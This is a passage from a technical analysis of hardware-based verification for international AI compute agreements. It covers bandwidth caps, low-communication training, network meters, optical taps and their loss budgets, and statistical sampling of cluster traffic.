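Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes similar inference pods, with memory and fast storage also limited to what each pod needs to serve a model of a fixed maximum size. So far the case for such caps rests largely on calculation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes work to test the idea experimentally on AI accelerators.

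### Training that communicates less

The main objection is that training may soon no longer need a fast network. In DiLoCo, a low-communication method from Google DeepMind, each copy of the model trains alone for many steps before the copies average their changes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites DeepMind research that cuts communication by two orders of magnitude, and warns that limits on connections between chips may quickly lose their effect.

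*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a developer who hides a training run across many small sites. Each site has the computing power of at most 16 H100s, and the run can last up to two years. The table shows the cheapest hardware that reaches 10²⁵ operations at different connection speeds.

| Connection per site | Sites | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
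| 1 Gb/s | 16 | $12.9 million |
| 100 Mb/s | 34 | $30.7 million |
| 30 Mb/s | 168 | $118.6 million |
| 10 Mb/s | 3,082 | $2.79 billion |

At 100 Mb/s, hiding the run costs about three times as much as training in one place. This estimate rests partly on a real run, Covenant-72B, which compressed its updates by a factor of 146 with little loss of quality and spent 94.5% of its time computing. But that run used only about a twentieth of 10²⁵ operations. Rahman fitted the simulator's main efficiency penalties to experiments on models with at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies of the model, so its results for larger runs are extrapolations.

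Rahman concludes that bandwidth caps are likely to fail, mainly because nobody could stop a hidden site from buying an ordinary internet connection. That objection applies to undeclared sites. In a declared data centre with inspected cables, Rahman's figures make a cap look more useful, since the cost rises about 24-fold as the cap drops from 30 to 10 Mb/s. Scher and Thiergart's cap is ten times lower still, although their pods are eight times larger than Rahman's sites and can do more work between exchanges.

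The longer the copies can train apart, the more low-communication training would weaken the cap. The following table shows how long one pod would take to send a full set of gradients for Llama 3.1 405B. The 25 Gb/s figure comes from a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The draft uses it to define a cluster, not to cap traffic: chips count as one cluster if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 Gb/s, or if they share a site or work together over a network.

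| Speed between groups | Full gradients (810 GB) | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1,050 Gb/s (Llama example) | 6.2 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
| 25 Gb/s (draft treaty) | 4.3 minutes | 2.6 seconds |
| 100 Mb/s (ordinary internet) | 18 hours | 11 minutes |
| 1 Mb/s (Scher and Thiergart) | 75 days | 18 hours |

In 18 hours, each pod could complete about 10,000 training steps. The DiLoCo tests that Scher and Thiergart cite used up to 500 steps between exchanges. This worked well for a model with 150 million parameters, but a model with 1.1 billion lost some quality at 125 steps and more at 500. Pods could also exchange gradients during the full-speed window for loading models, but a window every 48 hours means about 28,000 steps between exchanges. If researchers found a way to train well with such long gaps, or to compress the exchanges much further, the cap would have to be lower, and it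 is already only slightly above what text inference needs.

Reinforcement learning raises a separate objection, because most of its computing can be inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a hypothetical developer that uses 95% of its computing power to generate and score answers in data centres with capped traffic, and the other 5% to calculate the updates in secret data centres. The answers are mostly text, so they would fit within the cap.

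Sending the updated model back would be harder. Scher and Thiergart cite early work suggesting that models can be compressed to about one bit per parameter, which would shrink a 405-billion-parameter model to 51 gigabytes. Sending that much data at 1 Mb/s would still take nearly five days, so the developer would probably wait for the full-speed window. Inspectors could therefore influence the pace of this kind of training by deciding how often the window opens.

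### Separating the rule's effect from the meter's cost

The rule is meant to slow forbidden training a hundredfold. Slower model loading, extra delay on permitted traffic and crashes from faulty equipment are unwanted side effects of enforcing it. Measuring a slow job once can't separate the intended slowdown from these side effects, so a fair test must run the same job three times: without the meter, with the meter in place but the cap off, and with the cap on.

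In the 10-gigabyte example, suppose these runs take 0.10, 0.11 and 1.05 seconds. The meter adds 0.01 seconds even when it isn't limiting traffic. With the cap, the run should take 1 second, so the extra 0.05 seconds is an enforcement error. For a permitted job, which should stay below the cap, any difference between the first and last runs is an unintended delay.

### BlueField Astra

NVIDIA's BlueField Astra, part of the Vera Rubin platform, is probably the commercial product closest to a gating meter. In a post introducing it, NVIDIA describes a dedicated connection from the BlueField-4 DPU to each ConnectX-9 SuperNIC in the compute tray. A cloud company's software on the DPU sends rules over this connection, such as which machines a tenant may reach, and the SuperNIC applies them in its own hardware as packets pass. The tenant can use the SuperNIC to move data but can't see or change its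 settings, even when renting the whole server.

This confirms the arrangement ServeTheHome's reporter inferred. In another post, NVIDIA says that not all of the tray's GPU traffic passes through the DPU's own 800 Gb/s port. The design therefore avoids the memory bottleneck that limits inline software on Arm cores.

NVIDIA claims that the cards enforce policy at line rate, but gives no packet size, number of rules or added delay. ServeTheHome describes an NVIDIA chart, shown in the company's talk, in which bandwidth for encrypted traffic grew almost in proportion to the number of network cards. Neither the posts nor ServeTheHome's report cites an independent test or compares a training job's step time with the rules on and off. The policies NVIDIA lists mostly cover isolation, access and encryption. They don't include a bandwidth cap on training, though the cards might be able to apply one.

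For verification, the larger problem is who controls the DPU. Astra protects a cloud company from its tenants, but under an international agreement the cloud company may be the one under inspection. Similarly, a developer that owns its cluster would control both the DPU and the servers it restricts. Inspectors would need proof of which rules were installed on the DPU and some way to detect changes.

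### A firewall on the DPU

According to Tech Field Day's summary of a talk by Cisco's Javed Asghar on securing AI inference, Cisco's smart switches can filter traffic on the front-end (north-south) network, but they can't keep up with the 400 and 800 Gb/s demands of newer servers. Cisco therefore runs its Hypershield firewall on the BlueField card in each server, so that every server filters its own traffic.

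The firewall can protect only the network its card is on. The talk is about inference and the front end, and the summary mentions "east-west" filtering but does not describe a test on gradient traffic between GPUs. If separate SuperNICs carried a server's gradients, a firewall on the DPU would never receive them. Astra avoids this problem by applying the DPU's rules on the SuperNICs themselves.

Two features would still be useful in a meter. Operators can first run the firewall in monitor mode, which records traffic without blocking it, and use the records to work out which applications depend on each other. Before enforcing a proposed rule, an inspector could similarly check which permitted jobs it would break. The card also sends a record of every packet to a collector. At 64 bytes per record, full-size packets at 800 Gb/s would generate about 12 Gb/s of records in each direction, but minimum-size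 frames would generate about 600 Gb/s. Whether the card can do this without sampling, as Cisco claims, therefore depends heavily on packet size, which the summary does not give.

Asghar also estimated that adapting the software to each vendor's hardware takes 20% to 40% more development work, and that features reach NVIDIA cards and AMD-based switches one to three months apart. A regulator's meter would face similar delays.

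### Failing open or failing closed

An inline meter is one more thing that can break, and a faulty one could cause any of the failures listed in *Varuna* (2026), a paper on recovering from RDMA failures: links that stay down, links that flap and cards that stop working. According to the paper, such failures can slow AI training or stop it completely.

Designers have to choose in advance what happens to traffic when the meter fails. If it fails open, all traffic passes unchecked and the job continues, but the record has a gap, which gives an operator with something to hide a reason to make the meter fail. Failing closed prevents this by blocking all traffic, but the sending card then runs out of retries and the job is likely to crash.

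Whether a meter should fail open or fail closed depends on what the rule protects against. If the rule limits training runs that last for months, an hour without metering on one of 16,384 cards barely matters. If the rule is meant to keep a model's weights from leaving the building, the meter should fail closed, because a 400 Gb/s link can send all 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B in about 16 seconds.

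Failing closed wastes more computing time as the cluster grows. Suppose each card in the Llama example has a meter that fails once in 500,000 hours, or 57 years, on average. With 16,384 meters, one fails about every 31 hours. That would add about 42 interruptions to the 419 that Meta recorded over 54 days. If each failure crashed the job and lost 15 minutes of work, the job would lose about 170,000 GPU-hours, or 0.8% of the run, not counting restart time. The assumed failure rate may be too low for a meter on an optical cable, which would need its own transceivers. Lin, Zhou and colleagues cite Alibaba data in which 6.7% of training failures were attributed to optics and 9.1% to network cards.

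Software that can move traffic to a spare path would reduce the damage. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* reports that this feature cut idle GPU resources by nearly 90% on a production cluster of 24,000 GPUs. SHIFT can switch traffic to another card in the same server, but that card then has to carry the traffic of two. In the Llama example, this would double the all-reduce time to half a second and lengthen the step by up to 4%.

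SHIFT works for bulk gradient transfers because the same data can safely be written to the same place twice, as long as the receiver hasn't started to use it. It returns an error if the unfinished work includes an operation that would give the wrong result if repeated, such as adding to a counter. Lin, Zhou and colleagues tested it on only two servers with 100 Gb/s cards. The spare path would need a working meter too, or it would become a way around the rule.

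A meter can respond differently to different faults. If the controlling software crashes but the card keeps its rules, traffic can continue under the last approved policy. NVIDIA's posts on Astra do not explain what the SuperNICs do if the DPU stops responding. A designer could also give each rule an expiry time and have the card fall back to a slower rate if the rule isn't renewed. With a fallback of 80 Gb/s, the Llama job's steps would take at most 16% longer, and engineers could replace the meter without crashing the job.

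## When is it enough to examine a copy of the traffic?

A copy of the traffic is enough for counting and classifying, but gating needs a device in the live path. If a meter working from a copy is slow or breaks, part of the record is lost, but the training job isn't delayed. *Eliminating the GPU Tax*, a white paper from the monitoring-equipment company Niagara Networks, accepts inline devices on a data centre's front-end network but says operators should only observe the training fabric and place equipment there "never inline". Niagara sells the taps it recommends, and it gives no source for its claim that 0.1% packet loss can cut GPU use by more than 15%. However, its advice is consistent with the earlier test in which ordinary RoCE performed poorly in a ring all-reduce at the same loss rate.

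A busy 400 Gb/s link produces a copy of 400 Gb/s in each direction, and the receiving equipment must take it in at that speed. Niagara suggests truncating each packet to its first 128 to 256 bytes before passing it on. With full-size RoCE packets, keeping 128 bytes reduces the copy to about 12 Gb/s in each direction. This preserves the headers, but a device that hashes payloads must do so before truncation.

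### Splitters, mirror ports and retimers

An optical splitter is a passive glass component that diverts part of the light in a fibre into a second fibre. It has no buffer or processor, so it can't queue, drop or reorder packets. The only delay comes from any extra fibre, at about 5 nanoseconds per metre. A splitter copies everything on the fibre, including damaged packets, but it weakens the original signal.

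Mirroring uses a switch the operator already owns. The switch forwards each packet as usual and sends a duplicate out of a spare port, so the live link loses no light. But copying every packet once takes as many mirror ports as live ones, and if the copies exceed the mirror ports' capacity, the switch discards some. NEOX Networks' *NEOXPacketRaven Multimode Fiber TAPs User Manual* says mirror ports may also discard damaged packets, though NEOX has an interest in the comparison because it sells splitters, the alternative to mirroring. The larger weakness for an inspector is that the operator controls the switch and could leave some traffic out of the copy.

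Copper cables carry electrical signals, which a passive splitter can't divide at these speeds. A retimer, a chip that reads a weakened signal and sends out a clean one, could provide a copy because it already recovers the data. Cankaya puts the delay of current retimers at roughly 60 nanoseconds per hop and expects a longer delay on the newest copper links, which carry about 200 Gb/s per lane. Credo's *Multiprotocol Retimers and MACsec* describes the company's Blue Heron chip as the first retimer of its kind for those links.

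A delay of 60 nanoseconds at each of the 254 stages in the earlier ring would add 15 microseconds to an all-reduce. GPUs that split a layer between them exchange data much more often, but even 10,000 exchanges in a row, each crossing two retimers, would add only 1.2 milliseconds to the 6.2-second step, or 0.02%. Getting the copied data out is a harder problem than the delay, because standard retimers have no output for it and the manufacturer would have to add one. A switch manufacturer could instead build a copying circuit into the switch chip, which Cankaya expects would add no delay to live traffic. Cankaya expects either approach to take at least a year before manufacturing could begin.

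| Method | Added delay | Lost signal | Coverage | Can it intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical splitter | A few nanoseconds of extra fibre | 5% to 50% of the light, plus small losses | Everything on the tapped fibre | No |
| Switch mirroring | None by design, if the switch has spare capacity | None | Packets the switch is set to copy, up to the mirror port's capacity | No, although the switch itself can |
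| Retimer with an added output | About 60 ns per hop | None, because it rebuilds the signal | One electrical link | In principle, since traffic passes through it |

### How much light can a link spare?

Engineers measure optical losses in decibels (dB), a logarithmic unit, so they can add the losses along a link. A loss of 3 dB halves the light. Corning's *Network Performance* gives the power limits for 400G DR4, a standard that sends four 100 Gb/s signals each way on separate single-mode fibres. Each transmitter must send at least −2.9 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt), and the receiver must work with as little as −5.9 dBm. The difference, 3.0 dB, is the loss budget. The table applies this budget to a 100-metre link with two patch panels, using component losses from Cankaya and a 90/10 splitter, which leaves 90% of the light on the live link.

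| Item | Loss |
|---|---|
| Four connectors at 0.35 dB | 1.40 dB |
| 100 metres of fibre at 0.4 dB per kilometre | 0.04 dB |
| Light diverted by the splitter | 0.46 dB |
| Splitter imperfections and two splices | 0.30 dB |
| Total | 2.20 dB |
| Left from the 3.0 dB budget | 0.80 dB |

A 95/5 splitter would leave 1.04 dB to spare, while a 50/50 splitter would exceed the budget by 1.75 dB. Cankaya treats anything from 0.5 to 1.5 dB as marginal, so neither of the two workable splitters is comfortable on this link. Connectors that reflect too much light would cut the budget to 2.7 dB. But NVIDIA's cabling requirements limit the loss of this type of connector to 0.35 dB, so good ones should do better. Removing the patch panels would save another 0.7 dB.

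Real equipment often exceeds the minimum. Corning tested 400 Gb/s transceivers from several manufacturers through its own 50/50 taps, and all of them worked with 4.3 to 9.1 dB to spare. One receiver made no bit errors at −11.0 dBm, well below the official limit. But these were bench tests at half the rated distance, without the extra connectors of a real building. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centres showing that received power varied widely and that some links were below −8 dBm. Cankaya argues that even half a decibel of extra loss would measurably raise the number of failures on a fleet like that. Direktronik's guide to choosing taps recommends keeping some power in reserve for this reason.

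The monitoring receiver must also be able to read the weak copy. A 90/10 splitter gives it a tenth of the light. Cankaya compares this with what a sensitive laboratory receiver needs and finds that the result ranges from 0.3 dB too little light to 2.7 dB more than necessary, depending on the transmitter. Avalanche photodiodes, which are more sensitive detectors that manufacturers already use in long-distance equipment, would make up the shortfall. Cankaya expects the copy to need amplification on links that carry about 200 Gb/s per fibre.

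An 800 Gb/s link can be as easy to tap as a 400 Gb/s one. According to Cables Plus USA's *Ultralow Loss Fiber Connectivity*, 800G DR8 has the same 3.0 dB budget and also sends 100 Gb/s per fibre, but uses more fibres.

Short links often use multimode fibre, which is cheaper than single-mode but harder to tap. NVIDIA's *Transceivers and Fiber Details* lists both types for the company's 400 and 800 Gb/s equipment, with multimode limited to 50 metres. According to Cables Plus USA, 800 Gb/s multimode links can tolerate a loss of only 1.6 to 1.7 dB. Four connectors and 50 metres of fibre would use 1.55 dB of that, leaving too little for even a 95/5 splitter. Profitap's *F1M4 Datasheet* nevertheless lists a 50/50 multimode tap for 400 Gb/s links, with a loss of up to 4.2 dB. Strong transmitters might make up for that loss, but an operator would need to test this on the actual links. Cankaya estimates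 that replacing multimode transceivers at one level of the network would add about 1% to the cost of a data centre, or 0.1% if the operator ordered the right type from the start.

### Full capture at the data-centre edge

Taps are much cheaper where traffic enters and leaves the building. Cankaya's April 2026 note estimates that full capture there would cost less than 0.01% of the facility's cost. The estimate is based on published prices and traffic figures, not on a prototype.

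In the calculation, a unit of 256 GPUs serving a chatbot produces about 385,000 tokens per second. The software wraps each token in formatting that brings it to about 250 bytes, so the unit sends only 0.77 Gb/s to the outside world. A data centre with 200,000 GPUs has just under 800 such units, which together send about 600 Gb/s. Cankaya had no measurements of a real AI data centre's outside traffic, so he allowed for 100 times as much, or 60 terabits per second (Tb/s).

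Capturing 60 Tb/s would take about 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 transceivers at $450, for a total of $885,000. That is just under 0.01% of the $9.3 billion that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. The figure covers only materials, not the guards, cameras and inspections needed to make sure no cable bypasses the taps, which could easily cost more than the taps.

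A copy is enough to record AI cluster traffic, but Cankaya prefers an inline device because an operator could hide messages in packet timing or unused header fields, and only a device in the path can erase them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes such a device, the Secure Gateway Device. It fills the unused header fields with random values that neither the operator nor the inspector controls, and releases packets on a fixed schedule. It also hashes the payloads and sends the inspector only the hashes. Optical splitters let the operator and the inspector check each other's equipment.

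The fixed schedule could hold packets for 10 milliseconds. A chatbot user would hardly notice, because the model takes about 30 milliseconds to generate each token. The gateway is practical only because it stays off the training fabric, where the same delay at every stage of the 254-stage ring would add 2.5 seconds to an all-reduce that normally takes a quarter of a second.

Cankaya and colleagues have not built the hardware. Their Python simulation handled about 39 Mb/s, although they point to earlier devices that cleaned headers at 100 Gb/s. The gateway is meant to keep the results of hidden computing from leaving the data centre, not to stop the computing itself, and an operator could still hide information in the model's answers. They estimate that this channel could carry up to 40 Mb/s for 200,000 GPUs in the worst case, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making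 the model's calculations exactly repeatable would reduce that rate, because the inspector could then check whether the answers were genuine.

### Sampling the accelerator network

Cankaya proposes placing splitters on every link in the training fabric but examining only a random sample. This would add an estimated 0.2% to 1.5% to the cost of the data centre, depending on which level of the network the inspector taps and whether the operator has to replace transceivers.

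The low figure covers the links between 256-GPU units. Each unit connects to the others through eight switches with 64 ports each, so

8 × 64 × 400 Gb/s = 204.8 Tb/s

Nobody could store that much traffic, but one FPGA can hash a 0.01% sample, which is about 20 Gb/s. Cankaya adds an optical switch that connects one randomly chosen link at a time to the FPGA. Including the splitters and receivers, the equipment costs about $25,000 for a unit worth $12 million.

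The calculation multiplies by 512 ports, but the cost estimate counts only 256 fibres. According to a footnote, half the ports face outward and half face the unit's own GPUs. The 256 outward links can carry 102.4 Tb/s in each direction, which matches 256 GPUs with 400 Gb/s each. The 204.8 Tb/s figure is therefore the total for both directions, and only half of it leaves the unit.

A link can also contain several fibres. CommScope lists eight for a 400G DR4 link, four in each direction, so the 256 links would contain 2,048 fibres. The transmitter spreads each packet over the four fibres in its direction, and a switch that connected only one would deliver unreadable fragments. Capturing both directions of a whole link might take eight optical switches instead of one. At Cankaya's price of $10,000 to $15,000 each, the total would rise to between $95,000 and $130,000, or 0.8% to 1.1% of the unit's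 cost. Links that combine all four signals on one fibre would avoid most of this problem. Cankaya lists signals spread over several fibres among the open questions.

The estimate for storage traffic is also inconsistent. The main text puts the cost of recording all of it as hashes at 0.3% to 0.5% of the data centre's cost, while an appendix gives 0.6% to 0.75%. The listed parts cost $35,000 to $60,000 per unit, which supports the lower range. The higher range seems to include about $40,000 for replacement transceivers, though the appendix presents it as the cost without them.

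Cankaya's estimate of worldwide demand also needs correcting. Cankaya assumes 15 million H100-equivalent chips, or about 58,600 units. At one optical switch per unit, they would need about 58,600 switches, not the 390,600 given, which matches the 100 million chips Epoch AI expects by 2027. Even so, manufacturers made only about 10,000 optical switches in 2023, and the forecast Cankaya cites for 2029 is just over 50,000, so supply could delay a rollout for years.

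Because gradients are hard to reproduce exactly, the taps may have to store the sampled data itself. At 20 Gb/s, each unit would store about 220 terabytes per day, so the sample would have to be smaller or the storage temporary. Each transfer would also need a label with the job, the training step and the layer, so that the inspector knows which part of the training to repeat.

### How many checks are enough?

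Sampling works because a cheat has to avoid every check. If a share p of the records is false and the inspector checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of an inspector who makes 3,200 checks when one record in 1,000 is false. The chance that every check misses is 0.999^3200, or about 4%, so the inspector has about a 96% chance of finding a false record. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the total number of records, as long as that total is much larger than the number checked. If false records are rarer, the inspector needs proportionally more checks to have the same chance of finding one.

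| Share of false records | Checks needed for a 96% chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 320 |
| 0.1% | 3,200 |
| 0.01% | 32,000 |
| 0.0001% | 3.2 million |

The formula assumes that the inspector picks records independently and at random, that the operator can't predict the picks, and that checking a false record always exposes it. If a check exposed a false record only half the time, 3,200 checks would have about an 80% chance of finding at least one.

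A sampler that watches one link at a time has difficulty collecting independent samples. Ten seconds of traffic from one link may contain more than 100 million packets, but they probably all belong to the same job, so they amount to little more than one check. Suppose a hidden job uses one of a unit's 256 links for an hour, while the sampler moves to a random link every ten seconds. The sampler makes 360 picks in that time and has about a 76% chance of finding the right link at least once. Shorter visits would improve the odds if each one still captured enough data to identify the job.

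The operator can also cheat by sending traffic over an untapped cable. The formula covers only false records among those the taps collect, so checking more records would not reveal that traffic.

### Checking a cluster against its declared work

Baker and colleagues sketch how an inspector could compare the operator's declarations with logs from tamper-evident taps on the links between servers. The taps' random samples would include kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU. The inspector would rerun some of these on computers that both sides trust, to confirm that the kernels do what the operator claims.

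The inspector must then work out whether the samples fit the declared code. They could predict from that code what the kernels and data should look like, or reconstruct the code from the samples. Baker and colleagues call this step unsolved, so for now an inspector might catch only obvious discrepancies from the logs.

Taps between servers capture less than taps between chips would. Kernels usually travel from the server's main processor to its GPUs over PCIe, so a tap on the gradient links would miss them. A tap outside the server would have to capture the program earlier, when the server loads it over the front-end or storage network. Baker and colleagues suggest that taps this far from the chips may work best as a supplement to rerunning parts of the declared job.

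The volume of data also limits taps. At 100 gigabytes per second, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Inspectors would also have to rule out unofficial routes such as hidden cables. A system with small margins of error might need a tap or sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices.

One optional check in the sketch requires more than a copy of the traffic. The tap would send a cluster enough random data to fill most of its memory, then request it back. A cluster that returned the data correctly would have had little memory left for another model at that moment. A passive splitter can't do this check because it can't send data.

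### Traffic that stays inside the rack

NVLink traffic bypasses the network cards, and where the links are copper, it never reaches an optical fibre. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 links 72 GPUs over copper cables inside one rack, and Cankaya cites a capacity of 130 terabytes per second for those links. If each GPU also had a 400 Gb/s network link, the rack's total network capacity in both directions would be 7.2 terabytes per second. A splitter on every fibre leaving the rack would then cover about a twentieth of the rack's combined NVLink and network capacity.

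This matters little if a training run needs hundreds of racks, because the copies of the model still have to exchange gradients over the fabric. It matters more as racks grow. NVIDIA plans a 576-GPU system, NVL576, and Cankaya argues that one such rack could train what counted as a frontier model in April 2026. If each GPU is five times as fast as an H100 and the job uses 39% of that speed, as in the earlier example, the rack would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 103 days without sending any gradients over a tapped link.

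Google's systems have a similar gap for a different reason. Their pods can contain more than 9,000 AI chips, enough for an entire frontier training run, and taps between pods would miss all the traffic inside each pod. Many of the links inside a pod are optical, but they send light both ways through the same fibre and pass through optical switches, which leaves little light to spare for a splitter.

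An inspector who can't see inside a rack or pod can still watch what goes in and comes out. The training data and the starting model have to come in, usually over the storage network, and the finished model has to leave before anyone outside can use it. Cankaya therefore expects taps at the edge and on storage links to become more important as racks grow. These taps would be less useful against an operator who secretly ran a model already approved for the cluster, because the servers would have no undeclared model to load.
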